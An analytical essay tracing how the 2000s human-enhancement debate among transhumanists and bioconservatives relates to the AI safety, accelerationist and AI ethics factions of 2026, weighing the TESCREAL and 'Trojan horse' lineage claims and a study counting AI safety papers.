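# How the human enhancement debates shaped today's AI safety and acceleration coalitions

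## The enhancement debate of the 2000s and the AI camps of 2026

Human enhancement means using technology to raise human capacities or lifespan beyond the normal range, rather than to cure disease. The usual examples are genetic engineering, drugs that sharpen memory, implants that connect a brain to a computer, and treatments that slow ageing. During the 2000s, philosophers, bioethicists, religious groups and activists argued over whether people should use these technologies on themselves and their children, and what governments should do about it. The most committed supporters called themselves transhumanists, and their opponents are known as bioconservatives.

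In 2026 the larger public argument is about artificial intelligence. The AI safety camp believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and wants research, rules or a halt to development to prevent one. Accelerationists, including those in effective accelerationism (e/acc), want companies to build AI faster and with little regulation. The AI ethics camp gives priority to present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuses and concentrated power.

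Many writers trace these camps to the enhancement debate, but they disagree about the connection. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat safety and acceleration as parts of one transhumanist movement. Others see today's split as a repeat of an old quarrel among transhumanists, and still others hold that worry about AI arose separately.

### Choosing a child's genes

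Whether parents should be allowed to select or alter their children's genes divided the parties of the 2000s more cleanly than most disputes. Selection was already possible, since a clinic could fertilise several eggs, test the embryos for a genetic disease and transfer one that did not carry it. Alteration was still a prospect, and would involve changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or an embryo. Biologists call this germline modification because the child could pass the change on to its descendants.

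Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In *Human Genetic Enhancements*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) applied this view to the germline. He described human nature as "a half-baked beginning" and listed what altered genes might bring: freedom from severe hereditary disease, quicker learning and a more robust immune system. Critics feared that parents who order a "designer baby" would come to see the child as a product. Bostrom agreed that this would be bad but saw no firm ground for expecting it. He pointed out that parents love children conceived by in vitro fertilisation or chosen by embryo screening, and that one could just as well guess that a healthy, clever child would be easier to love. Because such guesses could support either side and the possible gains are enormous, he put the burden of proof on those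 who want a ban. His evidence only partly supports his argument, because most of the families he had in mind had used medicine to have a child at all or to avoid a disease, not to pick a child for its talents.

Bostrom also wrote that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism", and he counted the extinction of intelligent life among the possible results of misusing technology. Not every scholar accepts that the movement is this open-minded. Max More, the philosopher who first defined transhumanism in its modern sense, described it in part as the study of the promises and dangers of enhancing technologies. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* objects that this description underplays the movement's faith in a good outcome, since a study that found the dangers greater than the benefits would seem to go against the ideology.

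Transhumanists disagreed mainly about the role of the state. Extropianism, the libertarian form, grew up around More and his Extropy Institute in California from the late 1980s. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) lists its principles, including "boundless expansion", "self-transformation" and "spontaneous order", which is the idea that good arrangements arise from free exchange without a central plan. More later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" and distanced himself from the libertarian element. The original principles favour leaving genetic choices to parents, and a laissez-faire programme has no obvious place for public funding. The libertarian magazine Reason took a similar position but accepted a narrow role for the law. In its view, a small risk might be worth taking to improve a child's health but hardly to give the child red hair, and the law might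 have to limit parents to changes in general capacities to prevent rare cases of misconduct.

Bostrom thought that leaving all decisions about enhancing children to parents was consistent with transhumanism but not its best policy. He took the libertarian case seriously because states had committed the worst crimes of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. But the child-to-be has the most at stake and cannot consent. So he would outlaw modifications that parents intend as harmful, that limit a child's opportunities or that carry too much risk. He would also consider subsidising basic enhancements for families who cannot afford them, much as states pay for schooling. For the foreseeable future, he would not make enhancements compulsory, except perhaps in extreme cases with no alternative treatment.

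Technoprogressivism, the left wing of transhumanism, went further in this direction. Technoprogressives want the state to regulate enhancement and automation, subsidize them and make them available to everyone. In *Citizen Cyborg*, the sociologist James Hughes (2004) called his version "democratic transhumanism" and offered it as a third way between the opponents of enhancement and its uncritical enthusiasts. In a later chapter, *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement*, Hughes (2009) explained how a public health system could decide what to pay for. It would rank treatments by how many quality-adjusted life years (years of life gained, multiplied by their quality) they yield per dollar. Basic insurance would cover treatments that scored well, whether they cured an illness or improved a healthy person. Regulators would test for safety and effectiveness and stay neutral about what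 adults use the technology for.

The World Transhumanist Association (WTA), the movement's membership body, turned these ideas into a formal position. Hughes (2015), in *Transhumanist Position on Human Germline Genetic Modification*, reprinted the text, which the WTA's board adopted unanimously on 24 December 2004. Its main demands were specific:

- Existing drug regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, should judge inheritable gene therapies by their clinical risks and benefits alone, and should not hold them to a higher standard of safety than unassisted reproduction.
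- Governments should fund research on them, including human trials, and the US National Institutes of Health should drop its ban on such funding.
- No law should separate "therapy" from "enhancement", and no international treaty should ban inheritable modification.
- Public policy should make safe therapies as widely available as possible, with priority for health, longevity and intelligence over traits such as height.

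The document was permissive. It would not have required human trials to show a low risk of birth defects beyond the first generation, and the board opposed a compulsory registry of the people treated. But the document gave the state a much larger role than an extropian would have liked.

Libertarians objected to this trust in democratic government. Reason pointed out that Germany, France, Sweden and Britain, the kind of social democracies Hughes admired, already outlawed many of the technologies he wanted to spread. Hughes's own later examples strengthen the objection. Italy restricted assisted reproduction in 2004, shutting out single women and lesbians, and those with money went to clinics elsewhere in Europe. Hughes concluded that national bans punish only the poor. That gives voters a reason to reject such bans but doesn't ensure that they will.

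Bioconservatism is opposition to human enhancement on grounds of dignity, human nature, equality or religion, and it has adherents on both the right and the left. Bioconservatives accept medicine as therapy but tend to oppose using it for anything more. On the right, according to Hughes, the physician and ethicist Leon Kass had opposed every intervention in human reproduction from in vitro fertilisation to cloning. On the left, the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a treaty that would make inheritable genetic modification a "crime against humanity", because they feared that enhanced and unenhanced people would end up killing each other. Some religious conservatives even opposed funding research on the question. In 2006 a coalition of Christian groups campaigned against a federal grant to the bioethicist Maxwell Mehlman to draft ethical guidelines for research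 on genetic enhancement.

### From the Extropy Institute to *Citizen Cyborg*

The organised movement began in 1988, when More and a co-editor who wrote as Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. In his history, Bostrom gives the institute's email list more weight than its conferences because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s. Regulars included the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg.

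Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the WTA in early 1998. They wanted it to be open to transhumanists of all political views and free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. Bostrom (1998), in *Announcement*, told the Extropians' email list on 2 February that the association aimed to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". The WTA remained a loose network until 2001, when Hughes met Bostrom and the philosopher Mark Walker and took over organising it. By Bostrom's count, it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries in 2005, and volunteers did all its work. It later took the name Humanity+.

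Thinking machines were part of the transhumanist programme from early on. Singularitarianism is the belief that machine intelligence will soon surpass ours and that steering this event is the most important task. Its followers overlapped with the rest of the transhumanist movement and met in the same places. Bostrom reported, however, that transhumanists disagreed about whether such a sudden change was likely. In 2002 he introduced the term "existential risk" for an event that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He ranked superintelligent machines high among these risks.

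President George W. Bush set up the President's Council on Bioethics in 2001 and appointed Kass, an opponent of enhancement, as its chairman. In 2003 the council published *Beyond Therapy*, a critical report on enhancement from mood-altering drugs to life extension. Hughes called the appointment a concession to the religious right and accused Kass of stacking the council with conservatives. Hughes was himself involved in the dispute, but his account of the council's effect is plausible. He says it gave opponents of enhancement an official platform and pushed liberal bioethicists, who had until then discussed these matters as colleagues, to take sides.

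One of its members was the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, whose book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) argued that liberal democracy rests on something all humans share, which he called "Factor X", and that enhancement could destroy it. The treaty proposal by Annas and his co-authors appeared the same year, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben published *Enough*, a book against enhancement, in 2003. In a 2004 essay, Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. *Citizen Cyborg* and the WTA's germline statement also appeared that year, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a small think tank for the movement's left wing, was founded.

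### Hughes's third axis

Hughes drew a general theory of politics from these events. He argued that the movements and parties of the twentieth century had divided over two questions. The economic question was how far the state should tax, regulate and redistribute, and the cultural question covered religion, nation, sexuality and civil liberties. A libertarian is conservative on economics and progressive on culture, and a populist is the reverse. Hughes proposed that biotechnology had added a further question, which he called biopolitics, about whether to welcome or reject technologies that change the human body and mind. (The word also has older meanings, four of which Hughes distinguishes in *Biopolitics*.) People's views on economics and culture would not determine their views on enhancement, so old allies would split over it and old opponents would end up on the same side.

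He placed four American coalitions on this map.

| Coalition | Economics | Culture | Enhancement | Organisations on Hughes's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technoprogressives | Left | Progressive | For | Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies |
| Libertarian transhumanists | Free market | Progressive | For | *Reason*, Foresight Institute |
| Left bioconservatives | Left | Progressive | Against | Center for Genetics and Society, Friends of the Earth |
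| Right bioconservatives | Right | Conservative | Against | Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity, Ethics and Public Policy Center |

Several alliances supported the theory. The former socialist activist Jeremy Rifkin had brought Catholic conservatives and feminists together against surrogate motherhood, and Greens and the Christian right together against patents on DNA. In 2001 he persuaded prominent progressives to join conservatives in calling for a ban on cloning embryos for stem cells. Two years later Andrews and Nigel Cameron, a Christian conservative, founded an institute in Chicago that united about a dozen activists from each side. On the other side of the debate, socialists and libertarians who favoured enhancement worked together in the WTA. *Trans-Human Expressway*, a hostile review in Reason, called *Citizen Cyborg* "wrongheaded" about government but made the same prediction,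 that the chief divide of the new century would be between transhumanists and bioconservatives.

The theory also had weak points. Three questions with two answers each allow eight combinations, but Hughes could find organised groups for only four. Andrews and Cameron's institute was largely defunct when he listed it. Bostrom noticed one of the gaps, remarking that cultural conservatives who favoured enhancement were hard to find. People's cultural politics therefore predicted much of their biopolitics, at least on the right, and Hughes granted that his axis was "not entirely orthogonal" to the others. Dale Carrico, the Berkeley lecturer who did much to spread the word "technoprogressive", rejected both the separate axis and the transhumanist label. He saw no reason for the left to make tactical alliances with libertarians or with left-wing bioconservatives.

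The idea of a political dimension beyond left and right has nonetheless survived. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes an "up wing" of techno-utopians and a "down wing" of their critics, who disagree about AI among other issues.

### Six factions in late 2026

No agreed list of the AI camps exists. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) counted three, and distinguished people concerned with far-future risks from people alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes of the day. Three years on, McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, presented the argument to American radio audiences as one among many competing voices, with no two clear sides. The most detailed current map comes from Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, updated her guide on 6 November, just after the US midterm elections,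 and names six:

- **Tech Right:** investors and technology executives who expect abundance from AI, think that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and want a single federal law to override those of the states.
- **AI Safety:** people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for the leading laboratories now, with support from both parties.
- **AI Ethics:** critics for whom unsafe AI means biased and discriminatory AI, and who have influence on policy but spent nothing on the elections.
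- **AI Populists:** progressives, trade unionists and some technology workers who think the trouble lies in who controls AI and much less in the technology.
- **MAGA Populists:** voters and politicians of Donald Trump's movement who distrust the large technology companies, oppose data centres near their homes and worry about what chatbots do to children.
- **Pragmatists:** people who work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

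This list comes from one institute and groups people by their part in American politics, so a researcher in London or Beijing may fit none of the six groups. The groups also don't match the looser names in general use. Most of the Tech Right are accelerationists, but an accelerationist need not be on the right or have any interest in elections. The AI ethics camp, broadly meaning those who put present harms first, includes many of Gage's AI Populists.

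Much of the confusion comes from shared vocabulary. In *The AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the guide, Gage notes that "safety" can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children, while the Tech Right takes it to mean a scheme by large companies to write their own regulations. She also argues that the AI Populists start by asking who has power, while the other factions start by asking what AI is.

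Hughes's forecast can be compared with these line-ups, which do include alliances across left and right. When the Tech Right sought a moratorium on state AI laws, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and the socialist Bernie Sanders opposed it, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. The Senate struck the moratorium out of a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In November 2026 voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, with AI Populists and MAGA Populists on the same side. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) adds that Greg Casar, who chairs the Progressive Caucus in the House of Representatives, has sought common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance.

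These alliances have the form that Hughes predicted, but they concern AI rather than human enhancement. According to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, conservative sceptics worry about lost jobs, an economy remade around Big Tech, power in the hands of an unaccountable few, and harm to families and local communities. A bioconservative of 2003 would have recognised some of these worries. Others, such as jobs and concentrated wealth, belong to Hughes's old economic axis. Not every alliance is evidence of a new axis, either. A vote of 99 to 1 is too lopsided to show a division, and progressives and libertarians had worked together on surveillance long before AI made it topical. The AI Safety faction also has no clear place on Hughes's map, since its largest funder in the midterms, Anthropic, builds the systems that the faction wants to regulate.

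### Three tests for descent

Similarities between the sides in the enhancement debate of 2004 and the AI factions of 2026 are weak evidence of descent. Right-wing AI sceptics, for example, may sound like Kass without having read him. A claim that an AI camp descends from the enhancement debate implies that something passed from one to the other, and it should meet three conditions.

A claim of influence needs a traceable route: people who moved, an organisation that handed over its staff or members, money, or a text that later writers read and used. The path from extropianism to the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) easily meets this condition. Bostrom announced the WTA on the Extropians' own email list, and Max More contributed to its founding FAQ. The link to Friedrich Nietzsche is weaker. His call to overcome man sounds like transhumanism, and Bostrom admits a surface similarity, but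 Nietzsche meant personal growth and cultural refinement, not the use of technology. Bostrom thinks the movement has at least as much in common with the liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill. But members of a movement often choose which predecessors to claim, so Mill's influence also needs a traceable route.

A route from the enhancement debates to today's AI camps is not enough to show influence, because people change their minds when they join new groups. The camps must also have inherited a distinctive belief that they would probably not otherwise hold. Bostrom's definition of existential risk is a better marker of this than the wish for powerful technology to be safe, which almost everyone shares. The definition puts the permanent loss of humanity's potential in the same class as extinction, so a world in which people survive comfortably but never become much more than they are could count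 as a catastrophe. Few people would come to that view without some prior belief in a posthuman future worth reaching.

The remaining condition is to rule out independent origin, and the bioconservatives show why. Religious conservatives and left-wing environmentalists both wanted to ban the genetic modification of human beings. Bostrom traces their views to sources as different as a God-given natural order, the Romantic idea of nature and Karl Marx's analysis of technology under capitalism. The two groups reached their position separately and met afterwards, although their common demand and the Chicago office some of their leaders had shared could suggest that one had taught the other. Before crediting transhumanists with an idea about AI, one has to ask whether computer scientists, economists or novelists had it first, and whether the people who hold it now could have learned it from them.

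## The view that safety and acceleration are one transhumanist movement

Gebru and Torres make the broadest claim about descent. They argue that the people who warn that AI could end humanity and the people who want to build it faster belong to one movement, which grew out of transhumanism and, further back, eugenics. Mollie Gleiberman, who studied effective altruism as a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, makes the more pointed accusation that transhumanists disguised their programme, first as a way of saving lives and later as work on safety. Her claim requires evidence of what people intended, whereas memberships, friendships and reading lists can establish a shared ancestry.

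### Seven ideologies under one acronym

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the online journal First Monday in April 2024, but the acronym was already in use. Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. He may have been joking, since the label came from his critics.

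The first three letters of TESCREAL stand for transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism. The C is for modern cosmism, which looks forward to minds spreading through the universe. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan's essay in the magazine Asterisk, treats cosmism as a near-synonym of extropianism. Rationalism here means a community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better, and it has little to do with the philosophical doctrine of the same name. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

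Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could take on almost any intellectual task. They read the writings of leading figures, collected journalists' reports on projects and funding, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists four features that Gebru and Torres think the seven ideologies share: common roots and overlapping communities, promises of paradise combined with warnings of apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes among their followers, and great influence in the technology industry, where several billionaires support them.

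The overlap of communities is the best supported of the four. Bostrom co-founded the WTA, defined existential risk and wrote the calculation about delayed space settlement that many longtermists rely on. Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians' email list and worked for an institute devoted to the Singularity before he founded the rationalist community. Most of the seven labels fit both men. But we can't infer what everyone else in these groups believes from a few people at the centre of several of them.

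Brennan, a critic of the acronym, concedes that the people it groups together share some beliefs. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects a powerful system to wipe out humanity. Andreessen thinks that delay will kill sick and hungry people whom AI could have saved. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both take voting and free speech for granted. An outsider who has never heard of transhumanism may need the acronym to follow the argument between Yudkowsky and Andreessen.

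Brennan objects that Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist can find the case for worrying about AI convincing and still reject transhumanism. This matters for tracing AI safety back to transhumanism, because the worry would then have spread without the belief in a posthuman future that made it distinctive.

### The eugenics claim

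In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanism connects modern AI to eugenics, which they divide into two waves. The first, which worked by controlling who had children, began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and declined in the 1970s. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the values behind much of the drive for AGI to the Anglo-American tradition of the first wave. It also says that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread among the people building AGI.

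The claim about origins depends heavily on the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. This connects eugenics to the word, but not necessarily to the later movement. Globaia's online digest of the paper dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s, so the claim also requires a link between the two across those thirty years.

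The movement traces its own history through people other than Huxley. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) follows Natasha Vita-More, Max More's wife, in tracing the word "transhuman" to the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who used it in 1966 while teaching in New York. Esfandiary later renamed himself FM-2030, befriended Vita-More in the early 1980s and became a supporter of the Californian extropians. He argued for world government, direct electronic democracy and a global consciousness beyond "nations, ethnic groups, races". Transhumanists have an obvious reason to prefer him as an ancestor to Huxley, who was president of a eugenics society. But FM-2030 also knew the founders personally, and showing a comparable link from Huxley would require evidence of letters, teachers or readers connecting him with them.

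The older tradition was also politically varied. *Cosmos politanism*, a study of transhumanist ideas about world order since the First World War, finds socialist and liberal versions from the interwar years onward, including Marxist plans for a world state. Hughes adds that the left stopped expressing interest in remaking human nature after the Nazis. If a link to interwar plans for better human beings is enough to discredit a later movement, it also discredits part of the socialist left.

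Gebru and Torres use newer material to argue that discriminatory attitudes survive. They quote offensive statements by leading figures and point to support for Charles Murray, an American writer on race and intelligence whose work they regard as scientific racism. They also describe a preoccupation with IQ, which they trace back to the first eugenicists. This is evidence about particular people and a habit of ranking minds, but a collection of quotations can't settle whether the attitudes are "pervasive", as they claim.

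Hughes's essay recounts how, in 2000, he revealed that a website in the "Transhuman webring", a set of sites that linked to each other, was full of neo-Nazi propaganda. The site's founder, who called himself Marcus Eugenicus, wanted state coercion to breed a superior species. Most participants abhorred his Nazism, but some sympathised with his attacks on political correctness, and others thought free speech required them to let him stay. The webring's owner would not expel him and closed the ring instead. A replacement ring banned racist sites. In February 2002 the WTA, the movement's main membership body, declared doctrines of racial superiority incompatible with transhumanism and named Marcus Eugenicus as unacceptable.

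Much of the dispute depends on what "eugenics" means. If it means trying to improve human heredity, most transhumanists of the 2000s were eugenicists, whatever their intellectual ancestry, because they defended parents who choose embryos or alter genes. Bostrom and the WTA rejected eugenics in the narrower sense of states deciding who may have children, usually based on a ranking of races. Gebru and Torres's second wave of eugenics fits the broad sense, but people are horrified by the word mostly because of the narrow one.

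Neither sense applies easily to an engineer who works on AGI and has no opinion about heredity. Gebru and Torres make the connection by describing AGI as a quest to create a superior being, an analogy between breeding better people and building a better mind. The analogy may be a good one, but it shows only a resemblance, which the tests for descent set aside as weak evidence.

### Paradise and apocalypse

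Gebru and Torres call the promise of an AGI utopia and the fear of an AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". A machine that could solve every human problem would also be powerful enough to destroy everyone, so people who believe in the promise tend to share the fear. They observe that many prominent people who warn of extinction still think AGI is worth the risk. A company can then present itself as a guardian of humanity while building the technology it warns about, which draws attention away from the harm its products do now and toward one that may never happen.

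Readers can accept part of Gebru and Torres's case even if they doubt the historical link to Galton. Engineers normally test a product against its intended use. Nobody can specify in advance everything that a system built for every purpose should and should not do, so it can't be tested adequately. Gebru and Torres conclude that such systems are inherently unsafe and that researchers should build tools with a defined scope. They add that training on enormous datasets uses up energy and leaves developers unable to document what their models have learned.

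The claim that safety and acceleration are one project is strongest for companies that both warn about AGI and develop it, and much weaker for people who want to stop. Torres, quoted by DAIR, says of effective altruism and effective accelerationism that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical." But people with the same vision of the distant future can want opposite laws, as the Tech Right and the AI Safety faction do. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on the most important policy question than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen.

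### Gleiberman's Trojan horse

In the working paper *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that effective altruism's leaders and funders use the movement as "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Her account begins in the late 1990s, when transhumanists who hoped to interest academics and officials found the extropians' contempt for government a liability. She treats Hughes's 2002 essay as central, calling it "an important strategy document".

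Hughes described a movement with a narrow base. In a poll of the Extropians' list in early 2002, more than 80% of respondents were men, over half were under 30, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. He thought such people had no answer to public worries about safety and fairness. He urged transhumanists to improve their chances of "attracting a mass following" by giving up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and supporting government action that would make the new technologies safe, effective and equally available.

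Next, in Gleiberman's account, transhumanists began to present their goals as humanitarian aid, which she calls "transhumanitarianism". At first they argued that their work would save lives. In 2002 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked, asked potential donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else, and presented smarter-than-human AI as a direct solution to cancer, AIDS and world hunger. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing, pointed out that over 100,000 people a day die of causes that almost never kill the young. He concluded that curing ageing would save more lives than any other work. He thought ageing research should mostly take priority even over feeding the starving, because it would add more healthy years.

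These appeals still sounded like blind faith in technology. Gleiberman argues that transhumanists found a better approach in talking about danger. Yudkowsky's project to bring about a good Singularity through "Friendly AI" became an effort to develop AI safely. Bostrom argued that preventing extinction should come before everything else, but he also thought that never developing advanced technology would be a catastrophe. Gleiberman calls this method "inoculation", which means admitting a project's flaws early so that critics can do less damage with them.

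According to Gleiberman, EA then brought the programme to the public. Newcomers learned that donations do the most good when they help poor people far away, for example by paying for bednets against malaria. People who became more involved heard that future generations are distant too, that they will vastly outnumber us, and that helping them means working on AI and biotechnology. She concludes that longtermism is transhumanism without its controversial origins.

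Her best evidence of ancestry is a comparison between the goals that extropians published from 1988 onward and the projects that the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist charity, invited people to propose in 2022. In both movements she finds space settlement and superintelligent AI, but also prediction markets, cryptocurrencies and charter cities, which are new towns with their own laws. Two unconnected groups are much less likely to arrive at the same odd assortment than at a shared wish for safe technology. There is also a direct link in a 2006 paper, in which Bostrom and Toby Ord, later a leading figure in EA, argued against the bias that makes people prefer things as they are.

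### Disguise or change of mind

None of this shows a disguise, and Gleiberman's sequence has a timing problem, because transhumanists were worrying about catastrophe before Hughes gave his advice. The WTA's founders began drafting their declaration in 1998 and published it in 1999. It warned that a war or an accident with powerful new technology could wipe out intelligent life. In his essay, Hughes praised this warning as a departure from the extropians, who he thought dismissed such dangers.

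Hughes also strategised in the open. In a message titled *The Politics of Transhumanism* on 6 January 2002, he invited the Extropians' list to read and correct an earlier version, and thanked More and Vita-More for fixing some errors. Yudkowsky (2002) replied angrily within two hours. He denied that believers in the Singularity dismissed its risks, and reminded the list that in an earlier debate about runaway nanotechnology he could claim "the most worried outlook". He was writing to fellow transhumanists, many of whom had little patience for worry, if Hughes was right about them. Yudkowsky would have had no reason to boast of his worry there if he had only wanted to reassure outsiders.

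The exchange also makes it unlikely that Hughes prompted the turn to AI safety. He ridiculed the Singularity as a "techno-Rapture" for alienated computer enthusiasts. Yudkowsky answered that Hughes had to deal with the technical arguments before blaming the belief on religious feeling. By March, Hughes had softened his text, granting that the belief was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument", though he kept the Rapture comparison. Hughes mostly used "safety" in the sense a drug regulator would. His advice in the essay can be traced to the WTA's germline statement of 2004, but there is no comparable link between the essay and Yudkowsky's institute.

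Hughes was open about wanting the movement both to look more democratic and to be more democratic. In another message, *Why democratic transhumanism*, he told his colleagues that realistic plans for regulation would "reassure the public". In the next paragraph he called anarcho-capitalism "bad social science" and contrasted Russia in the 1990s with the productive social democracies of Germany and Sweden. One subscriber objected, in a reply with the same subject line, that transhumanism could just as well have "technocrat communist roots". Subscribers had not agreed on a new image, let alone on a plan to deceive anyone.

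To prove the deliberate rebranding Gleiberman describes, a historian would want letters or minutes in which EA's founders planned to use poverty relief to attract recruits. Her documents are mainly published essays, fundraising pages and interviews, and most are equally consistent with a sincere change of mind, or no change at all. Bostrom told the Washington Post in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". In 2018 Nate Soares, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in a footnote to a public update that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to extinction by AGI. Both men wanted the technology and feared it, and they said so publicly. The philosopher Peter Singer also made the argument for helping the distant poor in 1972, independently of transhumanists.

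Gleiberman is less consistent about intent than her title phrase suggests. She grants in a footnote that effective altruists hold diverse views. Elsewhere she writes that many of them don't fully acknowledge that they are promoting these technologies, and that their investments may speed up harm "inadvertently", which conflicts with the idea that they are smuggling something in. These passages support a different and more plausible criticism, that money given for AI safety helped build the technology it was supposed to make safe. This criticism doesn't depend on anyone having a hidden purpose. Her main example is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, gave OpenAI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT set off a race among companies.

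Another difficulty is that, if warnings serve as inoculation, a transhumanist promotes AI both when he praises it and when he warns against it, with the warnings protecting the promotion from criticism. Gleiberman similarly describes EA's continued spending on global health as something the movement can fall back on to protect its reputation. On this reading, nothing an effective altruist says or funds could count against the theory. Yet support for stopping AI should count against it, since Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite pause is hard to explain as a way of promoting AI.

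### The charge of conspiracy thinking

Hughes returned to the argument in 2023, two decades after his essay, to defend the ideologies being criticized. He and Eli Sennesh accused the critics of a "style of conspiracy analysis", in which a toxic set of ideas spreads through a network of Silicon Valley elites, universities and charities. They agreed with some of the criticism of those elites, but thought that each ideology has a progressive wing which Gebru and Torres ignore, and that condemning the whole set discourages the left from thinking about the future. Hughes was partly defending his own work, since he had spent years building such a wing, but the history of socialist transhumanism supports his point about progressive wings.

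The word "conspiracy" fits Gleiberman's argument better than Gebru and Torres's, because a Trojan horse requires people who know what is inside it. Gebru and Torres describe overlapping communities and shared assumptions, which don't require secrecy, and it isn't paranoid to notice that Bostrom and Yudkowsky belong to most of the groups in their acronym.

Brennan considers the conduct that Torres finds sinister normal for any social movement: raising money, advising governments, courting persuasive speakers, and teaching people how to talk to journalists. Torres also fears that longtermists would sacrifice living people for trillions of future ones. Brennan replies that philosophers of all kinds discuss repugnant thought experiments, and that those who worry about AI mostly expect the danger within decades, when its victims would include people alive today. If so, the disagreement is about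 how likely the danger is and has little to do with the far future. Brennan is less convincing on Torres's own politics. Brennan concludes that Torres rejects technological progress altogether, based on a few sweeping sentences about halting innovation and ending growth, while conceding that Torres may have overstated them. Brennan does not address the eugenics claim.

Torres has an answer to the complaint about lumping people together. In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres accept that people working on AGI may be unaware of how close they are to these ideas, and that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". They argue that the ideologies drive the race anyway. This is reasonable, since a company's founders and funders can set its direction while most employees think about something else. But it narrows the claim to what motivated a fairly small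 number of influential people, which would have to be checked person by person.

Torres has some standing to make this argument. In an interview with the writer R. U. Sirius, Torres recalled encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and attacking it in one of the first papers Torres published. Torres later worked as a longtermist philosopher before turning against the movement. That experience explains Torres's knowledge of the field, but it may also make Torres a less fair judge of it.

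Some defenders have used the critics' method against them. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on EA's main discussion site, traces the complaint about secular millenarianism to Christian arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. Hughes had made the same complaint in 2002, and Yudkowsky's answer to him, that an idea's origin doesn't tell us whether it is true, applies to both sides.

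### A count of AI papers in November 2026

Research on AI itself now uses the lineage claim. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) ask how the growth of AI safety has affected work on harm to Black people. They cite Gebru and Torres for the view that much of the safety movement descends from first-wave eugenics, and conclude that its neglect of anti-Blackness is a feature of the movement's "intellectual roots and goals" rather than an accident.

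One study used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers. While 78% of ethics papers mentioned direct harm to society, only 11% of safety papers did. Race came up in just eight of the 2,182 papers on safety, and no safety paper made it a central topic or named Black or African-diaspora communities.

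These figures show a real gap, but part of it follows from the definitions. Each paper could have only one main category. Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as work on harms such as discrimination, and safety research as work on problems such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore nearly always count as ethics.

Indifference to race is also common in the rest of the field. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers focused on race, 55% of them at three ethics conferences. The other 114 or so were among some 67,600 papers at the machine learning and language conferences, or roughly one in 600. At that rate, we would expect three or four in a group the size of the safety papers. The safety papers included none, but the difference is too small to need a special explanation from eugenics, and most of the other researchers who ignored race did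 not work on safety. Silva and Oduro measured which harms researchers study, what evidence they accept and what words they use, none of which shows where the researchers got their ideas.

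## The view that today's split repeats a quarrel among transhumanists

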